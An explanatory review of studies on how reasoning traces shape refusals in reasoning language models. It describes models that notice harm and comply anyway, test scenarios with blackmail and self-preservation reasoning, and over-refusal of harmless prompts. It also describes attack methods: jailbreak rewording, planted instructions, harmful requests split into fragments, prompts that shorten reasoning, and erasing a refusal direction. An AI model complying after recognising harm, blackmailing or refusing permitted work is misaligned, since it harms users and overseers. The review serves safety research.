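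Neither setting reliably stopped the models from fulfilling reworded requests. With the most effective of the 20 styles, the models fulfilled 92.6% to 95.3% of the requests with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with it on.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found a less consistent pattern in the same model family. They used 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six topics and three levels of severity. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 3 for risk and for how easily someone could act on it, and the researchers used a list of stock phrases to identify explicit refusals. Thinking made the 0.6-billion-parameter model riskier, as in the other study, but made mid-sized models safer on all three measures. It also raised the risk in the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters.

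The two studies probably disagree about models with around 4 to 8 billion parameters, and part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. An average risk score can fall while the share of unsafe answers rises, if thinking makes the unsafe answers milder. Counting refusals with a phrase list also favors models that refuse in stock wording, which a reasoning trace might encourage. Latif and colleagues ran the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in a compressed 4-bit format, though they did so in both settings.

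Gao and colleagues attribute the result for the largest model to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a malicious request as a legitimate problem to solve. With thinking on, this model explicitly refused about 20% of the requests, compared with about 70% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. But the evidence that size is responsible comes from a single model. In the DeepSeek family, the original R1, with 671 billion parameters, had a better overall safety score than any of its six smaller distilled versions. Differences in safety training could explain both results.

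### A change in judgment or a change in caution

Ri and colleagues tested whether thinking made Qwen3's judgment worse or just made it more willing to help with everything, which unsafe rates alone can't show. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that look suspicious, and ran each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. In each mode, they labeled a prompt a refusal if more than half the answers were refusals. They then counted how many labels changed when thinking was on.

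Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and the type of prompt. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 Think and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

We can picture a model as estimating how harmful a request is and refusing if the estimate passes a cutoff. With better estimates, it would refuse harmful requests more often and harmless ones less often. Thinking seems mostly to move the cutoff, raising it in three of the models and lowering it in GPT-OSS-20B.

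A majority label misses small changes, such as a refusal rate that rises from 10% to 40%. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once counting any movement in the right direction and once using the average size of the change. Phi-4-Reasoning looked slightly better on these measures, but the overall conclusion did not change.

They chose hard prompts. Most of the harmful ones were jailbreaks, because the safer models already refused nearly everything on standard benchmarks. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. It already complied so often on both sets that the experiment could hardly detect a large increase in compliance. GPT-OSS-20B was the most cautious model to begin with, complying with 26.5% of the harmful prompts and refusing 44.9% of the harmless ones.

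Turning thinking off also puts some of these models in a situation they weren't trained for. Qwen3 learned to answer with or without a reasoning trace, but Olmo 3 Think learned always to write one, so its refusals without a trace may not show how it would behave if it had learned to answer directly.

Even with these limits, the results count against the idea that a trace generally lets a model weigh a request more carefully. The trace may instead amplify what the model learned to do in its reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall a policy in its trace, and it is the only one of the four models that became more cautious. With only one such model, this explanation is no more than plausible. The probes and resampled traces from the same study, covered in the next section, also suggest that the outcome is often settled early.

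### Noticing the harm and helping anyway

A reasoning trace can make a failure look deliberate. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that recognized that a request for help building a bomb was harmful, reasoned that the user could be a student, and then answered. They call this self-jailbreak, and Yong and Bach use a similar name for a similar failure.

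They gave several reasoning models 2,000 jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak and divided each trace into three stages, in which the model may notice a risk, then analyzes it, then decides how to respond. Llama Guard judged whether the final answer was harmful, and a large Qwen chat model judged whether the reasoning model had identified the risk in the first stage.

In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model had noticed the risk and then overridden its own assessment. In DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. Failure to notice the harm was the less common cause in every model. The self-jailbreaks were of three kinds:

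- **Warning** (57% to 59%): the model decides that a disclaimer makes it acceptable to answer.
- **Benign reframing** (37% to 41%): the model supplies an innocent purpose, such as education.
- **Logical fallacies** (2% to 5%): the model gets tangled in contradictory conditions in the prompt and reasons its way past the restriction.

These shares are much higher than the 20% to 60% of harmful answers that Yong and Bach attributed to self-jailbreaking, but the definitions differ. Yong and Bach looked for excuses in the model's reasoning, while more than half of the cases here are answers with a warning attached. Without those cases, R1 argued the harm away in about 40% of its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

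Mao and colleagues looked at what the traces contained when an answer was unsafe, so high shares like these don't show that the reasoning caused the failures. The same model might have answered unsafely without reasoning first, and the Qwen3 comparison suggests that it often would have. By the estimate above, about two-thirds of the requests that Qwen3-8B answered unsafely with thinking on also got an unsafe answer with it off. Those were mostly plain requests, so the proportion could differ for jailbreaks.

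The researchers also had each Qwen3 model rewrite the faulty stages of its reasoning, the risk analysis and the response plan, while keeping the part that recognized the harm. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected traces. This reduced Qwen3-32B's average unsafe rate on five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on mathematics, science and programming fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. STAR-1 reduced the unsafe rate to 14.9% but lowered the average score to 77.0%.

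The repair worked without changing the recognition stage, which fits Yong and Bach's finding that such models still recognize harm. However, the main comparison includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't test whether training on 15,000 harmful ones also made the model too ready to refuse.

### Thinking for longer

Early evidence that longer thinking helps came from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning while under attack. Both models are long out of date, but the study separated two kinds of restriction that later work has also found to behave differently.

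The first kind is a clear rule written in the prompt. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text, which an attacker controlled and used to try to make it answer 42. In another, the model had to look up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero in most settings.

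The second kind is a content restriction that the model has to remember from training. On a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, the model's resistance improved almost steadily as it reasoned more. But there was little sign that more reasoning helped when an attacking model could rewrite a harmful request, see how the target responded and try again up to 25 times. The attacker reliably succeeded within a few attempts.

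Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, until OpenAI's policy allowed the request. For example, one rewritten request asked only for a comparison of privacy tools. The judge compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted it as a success for the attacker, even though the model had arguably followed its policy. Their objection is fair, but it also means the test can't show whether reasoning makes this kind of restriction more robust.

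Tests with human attackers gave somewhat clearer evidence. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the averages for the three middle levels were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers tested each level with prompts that had succeeded at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each percentage is based on 80 prompts.

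The benefit also depends on the model using the extra time. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. o1-preview was much more resistant to this. A developer can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models. They controlled the length of the trace directly. If a model reached its budget, they closed the trace and prompted it for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The table gives approximate results for two of the models, and higher figures mean greater robustness.

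| Test | Model | 100 thinking tokens | 16,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions planted in data | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keeping a secret given in the prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

Longer thinking helped the model follow rules in the prompt but barely improved its handling of harmful requests. Wu and colleagues think the model improved on rules because their prompts stated the rule explicitly, so a longer trace gave it more chance to notice and apply the rule. They suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to settle.

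Another possible explanation is that longer thinking fails to help with harmful requests because the model hasn't fully internalized the restriction. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for responding safely to an attack: the model must tell instructions from data, a safety specification must exist, the model must know it, and the model must apply it to the case at hand. They think extra computation helps only with the last. If a model has only a vague idea of where a restriction ends, a longer trace gives it more time to apply that vague idea. Repeating the harmful requests with a written policy in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations, since the policy would supply the missing knowledge.

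Ri and colleagues made models reason past their normal stopping point by blocking the marker that ends the trace, and confirmed that the extra length had little effect on unsafe answers or over-refusal. Shortening the trace had more effect. As the trace approached its natural length, three of the models complied more and GPT-OSS-20B refused more, just as when thinking was switched on.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a hypothesis that would explain such differences between models. It predicts that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because they can apply their instructions to attacks that resemble something in their training data. In its experiments, reasoning and similar methods helped greatly only when a model was already robust enough, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. If the same holds for content restrictions, longer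 thinking is a poor substitute for safety training but could make good safety training more effective.

### Longer traces expose more

All of these results concern the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning trace, longer thinking made every type of failure more common. On harmful requests, the share of traces without harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the thinking budget grew.

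They explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose that each token has at least a probability $p$ of introducing something harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that a trace of $L$ tokens contains something harmful is then at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

The formula probably overstates the danger for a model that refuses. It assumes that every token carries at least a fixed risk of being harmful, but once the model has decided to refuse in its reasoning trace, that risk should drop to almost nothing. The measured decline on harmful requests was also much smaller than the decline on planted instructions, where the score of a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model fell from about 90% to below 20%.

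How much this matters depends on who can read the trace. Users of a downloadable model can see everything it writes, so harmful instructions are as useful to them in the trace as in the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' raw reasoning. Wu and colleagues warn that hiding it isn't complete protection, because attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning and some models use outside tools while they reason.

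### When the model has to work out the harm

In most of these tests, a model can recognize that a request is harmful as soon as it has read it, so it needs little reasoning to do so. Fu and colleagues built a test that requires more reasoning by splitting each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. For example, one fragment might mention an action without its target, and another the target without the action. They ended by asking the model simply to describe the complete procedure based on the facts provided. In some versions, they scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

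In tests of 15 models, an average of 100% of responses were safe when the harmful request appeared in full with no surrounding text, and 95% were safe when it appeared in full in the longest texts. When the models had to infer the request from fragments, these averages fell to 55% and 42%. A response counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful aim, so some responses counted as safe may have given partial help.

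The table shows the share of safe responses for two chat models and four reasoning models. The figures for fragments are averages over three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Full request, longest text | Fragments, no other text | Fragments, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 97% | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 91% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 100% | 44% | 60% |
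| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 40% |

Three of the reasoning models did clearly better than both chat models on the fragments, but Gemini 3 Pro did about as badly as the chat models. These models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning.

Varying the reasoning effort of a single model gives better evidence. With only the fragments in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In the longest texts, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. More thinking helped in both cases, but it helped most in the longest texts, where the fragments were hardest to put together.

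To see why, Fu and colleagues classified 900 responses from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort, using texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Effort | Safe | Didn't recognize the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognizing harm it had missed at low effort. Mao and colleagues found almost the reverse with jailbreaks, where the models usually noticed the harm and helped anyway. As effort increased, the number of responses that gave a warning and then complied fell more slowly, and hardly at all between low and medium effort. More thinking seems to help a model find hidden harm more than it helps the model act on harm it has already found.

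When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests into fragments in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95% to 100% of them, so the models' failures on fragments weren't mainly due to poor reading. The result also makes it less likely that the model was simply refusing anything that arrived in pieces, although the researchers didn't repeat this check at each level of effort. GPT-OSS-20B becomes more cautious in general when it thinks, so some of the gain at high effort may come from caution.

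The benefit may not extend to models with weaker safety training. Both models in the effort experiments are from OpenAI, which trained them to reason about its policy. A model such as Qwen3-8B might also work out the hidden aim if it thought for longer, but still fulfill it.

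## Where in the reasoning the decision to refuse is made

The comparisons with thinking on and off show that a trace changes the outcome for a minority of requests, but not where in the trace this happens. Two studies of open reasoning models looked for the point of decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences whether a model refuses, while Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is largely predictable before the model writes any reasoning. Both are probably right, although their conclusions seem to conflict. On most requests the outcome hardly varies from one trace to the next, but on some it depends on which trace the model writes.

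### Five traces for each request

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different reasoning traces. If a model always decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, those differences wouldn't affect its decision.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They added 500 borderline prompts for this test because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote 5 reasoning traces per prompt and 5 answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help.

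They then compared the standard deviation of scores across all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across answers that follow a single trace, averaged over the prompt's traces. Suppose a model writes two traces about the burglary request, and every answer after the first trace scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation across all the answers is 0.5, the largest possible, but within each trace it is 0, because all of the variation comes from which trace the model wrote.

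| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1 distill, Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the distilled R1 models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Because the prompt and the weights stayed the same, any consistent difference in outcomes between two traces must come from their text.

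These averages exaggerate the effect somewhat. If only one of a prompt's 25 answers complies by chance, the spread given the prompt is 0.20, but the average spread given the trace is only 0.08 because four of the five traces have no spread. Some of the reduction would therefore appear even if the traces had no influence.

Individual prompts give clearer evidence. The distilled Llama model wrote five traces for a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, and ten answers were sampled from each trace. For three of the traces, all ten answers were refusals, and for the other two, all ten fully complied. Chance can't plausibly explain this split.

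However, a complete trace usually includes the model's conclusion, and if that conclusion is to refuse, the answer will naturally be a refusal. To find where the model reaches the conclusion, researchers have to cut the trace off earlier.

### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which tracked how a model's chance of solving a problem changes from one sentence of its trace to the next. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. From each partial trace, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and a new answer 10 times.

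Repeated sampling matters because any one trace is only one of many the model could have written. *Thought Branches* (2025) illustrates this with test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Some traces contained sentences about self-preservation, which look like a motive, but resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method only to prompts where the trace clearly mattered, those with a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the trace. They sampled 32 such prompts for each model. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome usually became fixed early in the trace, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became fixed more gradually.

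They next had the distilled Llama model continue from opening sentences it had written, 15 times each, and did the same with the distilled Qwen model. The table shows parts of six of these sentences and the average compliance scores.

| Opening of the trace | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
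| "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I need to come up with some comments" (insults about a classmate) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| "the user is asking for help" (with the same insults) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

There seems to be a pattern in these opening sentences, although Yamaguchi and colleagues describe them as semantically similar. Their paper lists 28 for six requests. The nine that describe someone as "asking" for something all scored 0.07 or less on the Llama model. The other 19 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and the highest-scoring sentences treated the task as the model's own. Opening with "I need to" may lead the model to start solving a problem, as it would in mathematics, while opening with "the user is asking" may lead it to consider the request and the person behind it. If so, the effect of the opening sentence isn't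 arbitrary, but a refusal that depends on it is still fragile.

The sentences had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, although the Llama model had generated them. Both models learned to reason from R1's outputs, so they may have picked up the same associations. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test the sentences on R1 itself.

*SafeKey* (2025) examined 30 responses from each of two models, the distilled Llama model and a version of it trained on STAR-1. A trace typically starts by restating the request, and the next sentence usually indicates whether the model will reason about safety. The distilled model sometimes began by considering safety and then answered anyway, so that sentence doesn't guarantee a refusal.

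Training method may not explain why the distilled Llama model seemed to decide earlier than GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach the form of deliberation without its full function, but they note that the two models also differ in size. The prompts also differed. The published examples for the Llama model include the identity theft request, whereas those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B refuses most flagrant requests every time, so the prompts on which its outcome varied may have required more deliberation.

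### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested how well they could predict a refusal before the reasoning began. As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these numbers at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse.

The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that ended in refusal higher than one that ended in compliance, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When used to classify each prompt as "refuse" or "comply", the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with both outcomes weighted equally.

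A classifier that saw only the first token did little better than chance. Predictions were also poor through most of the prompt but improved sharply at its end, so the useful information was in what the model had computed from the whole request.

A probe can have a high AUROC even when the outcome for many prompts depends on the trace. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts, always complies with another 30, and refuses the remaining 40 half the time, depending on the trace. Even the best possible probe can't predict which of those 40 will end in refusal on a given run. It would still have an AUROC of 0.92, because only 16% of the pairs it has to rank come entirely from the uncertain group, and it ranks half of those correctly by chance. So an AUROC in the range that Ri and colleagues found is compatible with the trace determining the outcome for a large minority of prompts.

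The probe may also detect something other than a decision. Some kinds of request are nearly always refused, so a classifier given only the prompt's wording might also do well. Ri and colleagues compared the probe with the first word of the trace but not with the prompt text. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a very small study of medical requests, gives one reason to separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. It tracked a model's "verbalized thoughts" as the model read and then answered a request. Concern about safety appeared during reading in 11 of 14 cases that ended in refusal. Refusal language appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all of them once the model began to respond. In six other cases the model showed the same concern and then complied.

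### What changes after the first fifth of the trace

Ri and colleagues also measured how settled the outcome was at different points in the trace. They sampled 8 traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled 8 final answers after each cut. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement, called continuation variance, is

$$4q(1-q).$$

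If none of the eight answers is a refusal, the value is 0. With one refusal, $q$ is 0.125 and the value is $4 \times 0.125 \times 0.875 \approx 0.44$. With four refusals, $q$ is 0.5 and the value is 1, the maximum. If a fair coin decided each answer, the average value would be 0.875, because eight tosses often don't split evenly.

After the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further with longer prefixes. An average of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the cut traces gave evenly split answers and the rest gave unanimous answers, or that almost half had one dissenting answer. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace and that the rest mostly completes what the opening began.

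The measurement supports a slightly weaker claim, because the model had to answer immediately after each cut instead of finishing its reasoning. If all eight answers complied at the 20% mark and all eight refused at the end of the same trace, the measure would be 0 at both points, even though the outcome had reversed. Low values therefore show that the model has a firm answer at each point, but that answer could still change between points. Complete reversals can't be very common, though, since turning thinking on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues' method tests for reversals more directly because it lets the model finish its reasoning, but they used it only on prompts they had selected because the outcome was undecided.

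### Reasoning that changes direction

A trace often reads as though the model is changing its mind. The trace for the burglary request might include the possibility that the user is locked out of their own home, followed by the objection that the instructions would also help a burglar. Ri and colleagues tested whether such reversals affect the answer.

The researchers collected 4 traces for each of 500 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Three large models labeled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Wherever a trace switched between refusal and compliance, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from before the switch and 100 from after it. They called the outcome "locked" if at most 5% or at least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch were refusals.

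Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch. About 74% of the switches happened when the outcome was already fixed. If 97 of 100 answers are refusals before the objection about burglars and 98 are refusals after it, the objection reads like deliberation but has no measurable effect. The next table shows how many switches significantly changed the share of refusals.

| Model | Switches per trace | Switches that changed the outcome | Share |
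|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B switched least often, but its switches were the most likely to matter, which fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the model's outcomes form gradually. When a switch mattered in any of the models, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time, so real deliberation seems to occur, but rarely.

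The test has two limitations. The three labeling models agreed unanimously on only 64% of sentences. And with 100 answers on each side, a change from 50 refusals to 58 wouldn't count as significant, though several such changes could add up. *Thought Branches* found this kind of gradual influence from hints that affect a model's answer without appearing in its trace. But gradual influence can't explain how most of the switches could have affected the decision, because nearly all the answers already agreed when they occurred.

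### How both findings can be true

Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-level results come from prompts on which the trace made a large difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over whole collections of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues' own averages suggest that such undecided prompts are uncommon in some models. GPT-OSS-20B's average spread of 0.045 is what we would see if 9% of prompts split evenly and the rest never varied, and the equivalent figure for Qwen3-8B is 21%. Both studies tested these two models, and their results agree that most outcomes don't vary much. For the distilled R1 models the figure is 42% to 46%, so more depends on the trace. Ri and colleagues found an early signal in distilled R1 models too, but didn't run their main resampling tests on them.

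An outcome that is predictable before the reasoning begins can still depend on that reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed this with chat models that reasoned step by step on yes-or-no questions. In a task that involved spotting anachronisms in statements about history, a probe could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before they started reasoning (AUROC of at least 0.988). But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers. The models apparently leaned towards an answer from the start and usually wrote reasoning that agreed with it, but they followed different reasoning when they were given it.

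The opening sentences in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment may work similarly. A model that leans toward refusal will usually write an opening that leads to refusal, so a probe can predict the result, but the model can still write an opening that leads it to comply. Cox and colleagues also changed many answers by pushing the models' activations along the direction the probe had found, so that direction influenced the answers as well as predicting them. Yamaguchi and colleagues increased harmful compliance by removing a refusal direction from their models' activations.

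Another explanation is that many prompts don't call for deliberation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. On questions that mainly test recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start, long before it was evident in the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy and the evidence in the text improved together, most clearly in R1. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models solving ordinary reasoning tasks typically commit to an answer after one pivotal step, and that later hedging and checking barely change the answer's probability. Models therefore settle on answers before the trace ends in other tasks too, not only when they refuse. Most harmful requests are probably more like recall questions, because a model can recognize that burglary is a crime without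 working anything out. Ri and colleagues say that an early prediction isn't a fault when the request is unambiguous.

This excuse is only partly convincing, because their prompts were hard. Qwen3-8B complied with most of the harmful ones, so its outcomes were often predictable and wrong, and it would have benefited from reconsidering. Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests would be a better test of deliberation. Resampling the reasoning traces for those requests would show whether the outcome stays uncertain until the model has put the fragments together.

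Other measurements suggest that the timing varies between models. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained probes to predict whether s1.1-7B, which had lost many of its refusals during reasoning training, would answer safely. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of safe answers identified with the share of safe predictions that were correct. The score was about 50 before the trace began and rose steadily to 75–80 by its end, so much of the predictive information appeared only during the trace. They warn that the signal may not be causal.

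In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in several reasoning models with weak safety training, a probe's refusal score stayed high for most of the trace and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the less protected models' thinking short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

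Yin and colleagues interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may have learned to detect harm instead of an intention to refuse. In that case, the high score would mean the model kept recognizing the harm throughout its reasoning. That would fit the results of Yong and Bach and of Mao and colleagues, who found that models often recognized a request as harmful and then helped with it.

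### Whether safety methods add deliberation

If early commitment makes refusals unreliable, safety training might help by making the model reconsider. Ri and colleagues tested nine methods on their four models. Three intervene while the model is reasoning. SafePath, in the version they used, inserts its opening sentence without training. PSR checks every 32 tokens whether the text so far is harmful and, if it is, rewrites the latest part. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's uncertainty about its next words suddenly drops. The other six train the model. They include STAR-1, ThinkSafe and RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk.

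The table shows the results of five methods on two of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful prompts the model complied with, and the second is the share of harmless prompts it refused.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| SafePath (no training) | 68.2% / 13.5% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
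| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Most of the methods that reduced harmful compliance increased over-refusal. STAR-1 increased harmful compliance and reduced over-refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because it replaced some of the safety reasoning that OpenAI had trained into the model. RAPO increased both in that model.

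Qwen3-8B had little room to improve both figures because it already refused so few harmless prompts, so a comparison with random refusals is more informative. If it had refused a random 60% of the prompts it used to answer, its harmful compliance would have fallen to the same level as with RAPO, but it would have refused about 62% of the harmless prompts instead of the 35% it refused with RAPO. RAPO therefore taught it some ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. By the same calculation, STAR-1's 45.5% over-refusal was only a little better than the 56% that random refusals would have produced.

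The over-refusal rate also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues measured 1.2% after applying ThinkSafe to Qwen3-8B, while Ri and colleagues measured 44.6%. Ri and colleagues used harder harmless prompts and did their own training, and either could account for much of the difference.

The methods added little or no measurable deliberation, and those that intervene during reasoning mostly reduced it. With SafePath, Olmo 3 Think switched between refusing and complying 0.56 times per trace, down from 1.43, and switches that changed the outcome fell from 0.19 per trace to 0.03. An opening sentence about safety seems to commit the model to a cautious trace.

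The effects of training depended on where the training traces came from. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, the outcome was about as predictable from the first token as before, and switches of every kind became rarer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from elsewhere, reduced the average AUROC for this prediction by 0.11, so they may have made the models depend slightly less on their first reading of the prompt. With these two methods, switches became less common overall, but useful ones remained about as frequent.

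*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) gave Qwen3, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that their reasoning seldom became harmful. When it did, the answer usually became more harmful too. The models rarely explored a dangerous interpretation and then turned back, as they might after a wrong step in a mathematics problem. Kim and Kumar then tried to train this kind of backtracking directly.

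Kim and Kumar's method uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the reasoning trace and the answer. On harmful prompts, the trace tokens get more reward when the reasoning is harmful, up to a limit, while the answer tokens get more when the answer is safe. The model also trains on harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness. When they instead gave the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and the answers to harmless prompts got worse.

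The resulting model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. On a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, it scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.892 for the same starting model trained only on the safety of its answers to harmful prompts. It also recovered better when the researchers began its reasoning with harmful text, scoring 0.90 for safety on one set of prompts, compared with 0.87 for the version trained only on its answers and 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B.

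These results show that training can weaken the link between a harmful trace and a harmful answer, but they don't establish that SEAR deliberates. In one published example, the model starts planning blackmail in its trace and then abruptly writes that it should stop, with no sign of weighing the request. A model could learn to explore the harm and then refuse as a fixed routine. Applying Ri and colleagues' test to SEAR would show whether these shifts in the trace change the outcome or the model would have refused anyway.

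## How refusal is represented inside the network

Resampling measures how much a trace affects the outcome, but not what happens inside the model when it refuses. Researchers can study that by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether it still refuses. In chat models, a single internal signal seems to control most refusals. Reasoning models have a similar signal, but they also process their own traces as they write the answer, so whether they refuse may depend partly on the text of the trace.

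### One direction in chat models

We can picture a model's activations, the list of numbers it computes at each token, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of changing many of the numbers at once.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They used a simple method called difference of means, which compares the average activations $\mu$ for two groups of requests:

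$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. A burglary request with activations (4.5, 7) would count as similar to the harmful group, whatever its second number represents.

The researchers found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, with almost no effect on their general ability. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, but the researchers caution that its exact meaning is unclear.

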